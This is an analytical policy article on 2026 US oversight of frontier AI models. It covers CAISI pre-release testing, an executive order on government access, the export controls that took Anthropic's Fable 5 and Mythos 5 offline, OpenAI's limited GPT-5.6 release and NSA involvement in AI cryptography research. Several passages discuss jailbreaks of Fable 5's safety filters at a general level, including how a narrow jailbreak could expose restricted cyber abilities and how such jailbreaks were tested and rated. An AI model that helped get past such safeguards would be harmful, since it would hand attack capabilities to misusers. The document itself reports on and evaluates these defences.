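The government could already test models through CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI examine their models before release since 2024, and on 5 May it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for classified testing.

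These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot use them to stop a release. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May announcement as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

Trump was due to sign an executive order later that month. The draft gave the government 90 days of access to a model before its release, and he pulled it over concerns that the wait would hurt American developers competing with China. On 2 June, he signed a version that reduced the period to 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

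The change mattered to developers because frontier models are quickly surpassed. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months, so under the draft a model could have been out of date before its developer was free to release it.

### The order, step by step

The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets out how a model would pass from its developer to the government and then to other users.

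1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. This is a set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, with a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this means setting the threshold or judging each model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* takes it to mean deciding which models qualify.
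3. A developer with a model in training can ask the government whether it is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The framework has to include terms on confidentiality, theft by insiders, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The partners are supposed to use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's did.

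Under the order's text, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, although many summaries describe them as coming before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners then have exclusive access to the model.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, and many Project Glasswing partners had been working with the model for several weeks by 7 April. A full 30 days of government access would probably have delayed the partners and the repairs that the order is meant to encourage.

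Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse, where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find, and decide which patches to prepare and distribute first. Joining is voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine compares the idea to Project Glasswing. Coordination should reduce duplicate reports, a problem Anthropic has run into.

The clearinghouse will find it harder to speed up repairs. The order directs officials to seek grant money for developers of AI that detects flaws, although detection is no longer the main bottleneck. Ferren points out that school districts and water plants struggle to install the patches they already have. The government has also cut its cybersecurity workforce, which he thinks may explain why the Treasury is in charge instead of CISA. A separate clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local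 utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can therefore decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining. Biden's 2023 order was stricter in this respect because it required companies to report.

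### Criticisms and replies

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. According to Fortune (2026), a handful of companies attended a briefing and agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute could hardly have tested Mythos Preview without such sharing.

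CAISI has also become less open. Officials told it in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it can on most federal standards. The order does let officials share assessments with developers, and developers can ask about a model while it is still in training. There are also good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, and publishing them might show foreign intelligence services which techniques the NSA considers dangerous.

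That argument does not cover the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order does not classify the framework. Officials could publish the rules for choosing trusted partners without revealing any test questions. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to accept such judgements without evidence.

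**The NSA's discretion.** Ropes & Gray also objects that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, has the final word on commercial products. Foreign developers may be reluctant to hand their models to a US intelligence agency. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects government networks and collects foreign intelligence, and unpatched flaws can help it collect that intelligence. Under the order, it could have a powerful flaw-finding model a month before most defenders do. The terms are supposed to limit how officials use the model, but while those terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may keep the flaws it finds secret.

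On the other hand, few civilian agencies know as much about real attacks as the director's agency, and the director has to consult several other officials. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's colleague, thinks developers lack the national security experience to judge which risks are serious, while security officials lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. He sees the arrangement as a way for each to learn from the other. He also warns that a model that looks unremarkable in isolation can become a potent attack tool when connected to other software. A fixed definition could miss such cases, which is an argument for leaving the director some discretion.

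Participation under the order is voluntary, so a reckless developer can stay away. Ferren expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that voluntary testing by CAISI was enough, and that any mandatory checkpoint would become a political tool for whoever was in power. Trump could not easily have gone further. According to the legal journal Just Security, compulsory licensing would need a statutory basis, and the order cites none.

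Other critics think the order is already compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress makes this case from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the Foundation for American Innovation makes it from the right in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The foundation's evidence is that the administration had Fable 5 withdrawn within weeks of the order, and OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

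The government used export law for Fable 5, and section 3(c) does not restrict that law because it limits only what section 3 itself authorises. The episode therefore does not prove that the order compels anyone, but it gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, because the government can still restrict a model under other laws if its developer stays out of the framework.

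## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department used export law to impose a licensing requirement on two of Anthropic's models, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any such requirement for new models. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

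### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its filters block most security work, including many requests that are probably harmless. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved, since less than three months earlier it had considered no safeguards good enough for a public release.

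A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5's filters would give any user the abilities of Mythos 5.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could jailbreak the models, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026). Amazon's researchers had written a report on the problem. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the warning was hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

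Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials talked to Anthropic for hours that Friday but failed to persuade it to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but offering no details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.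 Without a complete shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of a huge number of customers in one evening, though Tech Policy Press acknowledged that the shutdown might also have served a political purpose.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness",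 and reports that the two sides disagreed over whether Amodei had been away at a wellness retreat.

Anthropic disputed most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company wrote that it had received only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The software flaws it had seen Fable 5 find this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of attack skills. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

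Accounts also differ on what happened before the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody had objected. Other sources told Fox Business that officials had described the launch as the first test of the new executive order. If so, the test had no rules yet, because the order's framework was not due until August.

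Anthropic later tested whether other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Many less capable models did, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders who looked at the evidence reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry thought the government's action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

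The government has published much less. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Jassy's call, so any new testing must have been quick. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

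Part of the disagreement is about what would justify a control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. The first is to restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic's defence relies on this approach, under which keeping Fable 5 from foreigners achieves little if Kimi K2.7 can do the same work. The second is to restrict any model with a sensitive capability, on the grounds that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. This is easier to administer, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

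An administration official told Axios that other models were below Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. On this view, it matters less that weaker models can find the same few flaws, because the danger lies in the other abilities that the filters block. Accounts differ on how many of those abilities the jailbreak exposed. Fox Business reported that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, while Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Unlike the government, Anthropic has given enough detail for others to check its claim.

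Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the controls to a possible second motive, fear of China, which could try to copy the model through distillation. Hoefer notes that the report of a China-linked group getting access to Mythos came from a single source, and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. The order's focus on foreigners is only weak evidence for this motive, because although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well as a foreign one, export law reaches only foreigners anyway.

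Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in court with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out one developer. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, which made punishment less plausible as the full explanation.

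### How Anthropic got its models back

After daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that allowed the organisations listed in an annex to use Mythos 5. It named more than 100, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to revise the licence requirement.

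He left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days only the version with fewer safeguards was available. This made some sense, because officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the public, and Fable 5 relied on the filters that were in dispute.

On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved American organisations for the time being. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, but wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on doing so.

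In his letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things. Anthropic's own post sets out four commitments:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials get early access to both the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers work alongside the government's testers.
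- Anthropic quickly tells the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, shares its threat reports before publishing them, and takes part in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It sets up research teams to work on the government's priorities and provides a "significant" amount of computing for official tests and research.
- It works with the government and other developers towards a voluntary common standard for security and testing.

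It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up, because it had already been working with government testers for nearly two years and describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the settlement largely returned things to how they were before 12 June. That is true of who could use the models, but Anthropic had now committed, while under export controls, to early government access, which Executive Order 14409 had left to each developer's choice.

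The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter stops a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. But the filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. But the scale does not specify who assigns the score, and in June the two sides disagreed about the facts as well as how much they mattered.

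### The legal argument

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, and the bureau neither publishes it nor takes comments first. According to Just Security, the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that there was no interagency review of the Anthropic letter.

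Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter relies on. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is in the regulations under that act. It lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

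Suppose a Canadian engineer living in Chicago on a work visa asks Fable 5 to explain an error message. To treat this as an export that needs a licence, the department has to establish that:

1. the model is a technology that export law covers;
2. the model's answer "releases" that technology to her;
3. a release to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to her home country;
4. no exception applies, and one of the cited provisions allows a licence requirement for such an export.

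Lawyers call a release of this kind a "deemed export", because a foreign national who learns a controlled design in Chicago can take the knowledge home. The regulations explicitly provide for it, and Congress appears to have accepted it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The other steps in the legal argument are more doubtful.

**Is the model a controlled technology?** Rozenshtein notes that the weights would be the easiest thing to control because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's computers, so a control on them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's letter covers the models themselves, which Mayer Brown calls a first. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the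 letter does not identify that item. The department also could not rely on a control list entry for model weights, because the only one ever written was part of the Biden rule it had abandoned in 2025.

Treating hosted access as an export is probably the weakest step in the argument. The engineer sends a question over the network and gets text back, but she never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. The bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought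 existing law did not cover it.

The department's best reply is that distillation makes giving access to a model similar to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. The analogy is reasonable but may understate the problem, since distillation can work with fairly few answers. Still, a single explanation of an error message reveals almost nothing about the technology. The distillation argument would support a limit on bulk use better than a ban on all use by foreigners.

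Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which each dangerous answer is a controlled technology because it contains information needed to build or use something like a hacking tool. This avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and the letter covers all answers, including the one about the error message. To justify that scope, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

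The regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated (15 C.F.R. § 734.7), and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, but Anthropic had published only the service, not the software behind it. The department would have trouble raising that objection, because it relies on the premise that a model is released whenever it answers a question. By that reasoning, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the whole world three days before the letter. The exemption is a much weaker defense for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

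**Do the cited provisions fit?** Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, and Canada is not one of them. The letter applied to all foreigners everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that worry. The power over emerging technologies in § 4817 fits a new AI model better, but it still depends on the concept of an export, so it does not solve the problem with hosted access.

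Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and had to guess which provisions it cited. The lawyers who wrote after reading the letter were more sceptical. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to bar some cloud services to Russia, but Harvard Law Review considers that law an even weaker basis for such controls, because the statute exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify.

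Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The department has shown that it can use such a letter to stop a model within hours, whether or not a court would accept the legal theory behind it.

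### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before the Anthropic shutdown. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to Lutnick about it on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, but only to a small group of partners. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request.

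The administration was again concerned about hacking. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration and OpenAI both considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model roughly matched the older Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the most serious level in its safety policy, but acknowledged that such tests cannot predict every use.

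About 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI did not name them. The company described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only gave the government a list. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, and that the request followed concerns in the offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Altman's complaint supports that report. According to teiss, he wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

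No export order required OpenAI to do any of this. The company called the limited preview a short-term step and the fastest way to a wider release, and objected to making it the normal procedure. But it chose the limited preview two weeks after the government stopped a competitor's model in an afternoon. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

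The restriction lasted 13 days. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July after the administration approved a broad release.

### Who chooses the users

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the kind of clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. CNBC then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the programme would also decide who could use new frontier models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* took this to mean that Anthropic's partner list for Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak, a similar programme, now needed explicit government approval. Quartz (2026) described the same report more cautiously, writing that the administration was "moving to take control" of these decisions.

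A White House official described the arrangement differently to CNBC, saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That is consistent with the order, which has the developer and the government choose trusted partners together and gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing them. It is harder to reconcile with the events of June, when Lutnick attached a list of permitted users to a letter and OpenAI changed a launch at officials' request. The two descriptions may both be accurate, since a company can be free to refuse and still have good reason to comply.

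When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters rather than rules that apply equally to everyone. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish a temporary entry on its control list stating which technical features cause concern, so that all developers would know whether the controls applied to them.

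Delay also risks letting foreign developers, whose releases Washington cannot control, overtake American ones. On the day of the CNBC report, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the controls on Anthropic a month earlier, warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it got bogged down in its own rules.

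The August framework was supposed to replace this improvisation. But Fortune reported that the secrecy around it extends to the list of trusted partners, so a company left off the list may have no way to learn why.

Anthropic continued to separate public models from restricted ones in its later releases. On 1 September it made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It later put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale, directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under its June commitments, Anthropic would have had to show officials any of these models that materially advanced the frontier. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials also influenced the release dates or the choice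 of vetted partners.

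## The NSA and AI research on breaking encryption

By late 2026 US officials were reportedly trying to influence AI developers' research on cryptography, as well as whom the developers serve. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and confirms who sent them. In early December the NSA urged a faster move to new encryption methods, partly because AI developers had privately reported weaknesses in existing ones. The New York Times then reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography.

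### What a mathematical shortcut would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret over an open network, as a browser and a bank do at the start of a visit. The bank has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which it keeps secret. The two are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one should take impractically long. The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update came from its manufacturer. Cryptography also protects private calls, Wi-Fi and power grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Anyone with a fast way to work out the private key could read secrets or forge signatures. A spy service would want such a method, and the bank's security staff would want to know about it so they could replace the vulnerable encryption.

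RSA, one of the two most common systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes. In a toy version, the bank multiplies 5 by 11 and publishes the result, 55, along with the number 3. To send the bank the number 7, a customer calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The bank raises 13 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7. The bank can work out the private number 27 because it knows the factors of 55 and needs a number that, when multiplied by 3, is one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone can factor 55, but the number in RSA-2048, the version that most websites using RSA rely on, has 617 digits. The other common system, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem and uses much shorter keys.

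Cryptographers trust these problems largely because people have tried for decades to solve them quickly and failed. If somebody succeeds, every browser, server and payment terminal that uses the affected encryption method will have to switch to another one, and the switch won't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. The NSA warned in an advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

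NIST has published replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, the "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers that could break both. These standards use different mathematics, so organisations can deal with the new weaknesses by finishing a migration that many had already planned.

### What officials and developers have confirmed

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not consider this an immediate and widespread threat. They called the companies "SI" companies, for "super intelligence", the name President Trump has tried to give AI. The government was already hurrying the migration under a separate order, Executive Order 14412, which Trump signed in June.

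The NSA's own advisory that day told owners of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information, to speed up their migration. They already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's list of approved algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites commonly use, Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the migration. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

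The fullest public account is the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and long predate language models. The companies wrote that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

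These secret findings are easy to confuse with four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, which describe a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. On 3 December, NIST said it remained confident in the new standards, seemingly in response to these papers and not to the secret findings. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods but did not name the affected algorithms.

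### What rests on unnamed sources

The reported pause is much less certain. The New York Times reported on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The Times also reported that the NSA had spent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards and was closely guarding the results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that article and others on the subject.

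Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, also reported a request to pause. According to the article, Google had also told the government about unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied. Neither article describes a legal order, and both rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may have talked to both outlets.

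On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' statement three days earlier had mentioned no request, but it did mention new safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These could limit the companies' own researchers as well as their customers, though a careful developer might add such safeguards without being asked. The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. The timing fits a request from the NSA, but Chen may have acted independently.

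Nobody has officially named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that there might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

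That difference may explain how the findings could be serious without being an emergency. The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. A method that took 2^100 steps would be more than 200 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But 2^100 is roughly 10^30, more than ten thousand times the 10^26 operations that Biden's order used as its threshold for training, and each step takes many operations. No existing data centre could complete the attack. The 2^100 figure is only an illustration, since nobody has published the size of the real improvement.

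VandeHei's description is consistent with a weakness of this kind. He reported that the developers had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

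### Secrecy and disclosure

The risk of theft is one reason to keep the findings secret. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A mathematical idea is also easier to steal than a model, because the outline of an attack might fit in an email, while the weights of a large model fill a hard drive.

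The other reason for secrecy is that replacing the internet's encryption will take years, and anyone who publishes an attack before then gives it to criminals as well as researchers. But secrecy may not last that long. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, other developers could find the same weaknesses while many organisations are still upgrading. Even a few months of secrecy would be valuable, though, because spies cannot use these weaknesses to read traffic they record after an organisation has switched to new encryption.

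Soghoian is more worried about the harm done by saying so little. An organisation that knew that only one kind of key was affected could replace that kind first. Without this information, it has to treat everything as urgent, and a rushed migration costs more and can take important systems offline. He compares such a migration to the work on the Y2K date problem, but without the years of planning and testing. The people best placed to explain the findings are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings and describes the migration as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

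The secrecy is also incomplete. Valsorda got his clue from the government's guidance, and rival researchers can do the same. From the announcement alone, they can learn that a search with AI is worth trying before they spend millions of dollars on computing. This weakens the case for hiding which methods are affected, though it doesn't mean the companies should publish the attack. Once officials have told everyone to replace both common systems, naming the weaker one would give attackers some help, but defenders would also know where to start.

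In Fortune, Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). In her view, researchers make cryptography stronger by trying to break it, since a method earns trust by surviving their attempts. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she said the findings do not show that current encryption is failing, but they do make it more important to have defences that can change quickly. Goldwasser also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption technology.

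This is a good argument against a long pause. If researchers in other countries keep working, a pause in the United States mostly delays defenders in learning what to fix. It is a weaker argument for publishing a working attack, because the companies can continue the research while keeping its methods secret. They claim to be doing roughly that, and cited Goldwasser in support. The reported plan for a small team coordinating with the NSA would also let some work continue, but with far fewer people checking it.

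The value of more research also depends on how many weaknesses there are to find. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that AI could vastly outperform people at breaking ciphers, including symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more optimistic in October, because cryptographers tend to build in more strength than they need. If Green is right, moving to the post-quantum standards might be only the first of several migrations, and organisations should build systems that let them swap cryptographic methods. That would be sensible even if Schneier is right, though less urgent.

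### An agency that breaks and protects codes

Unlike other agencies, the NSA has something to gain from keeping weaknesses in common encryption methods secret, because they could help it read other countries' messages. It has the same conflict of interest over software flaws. Under the reported arrangement for a small team, the NSA would learn of new attacks early and have a say in who else could study them.

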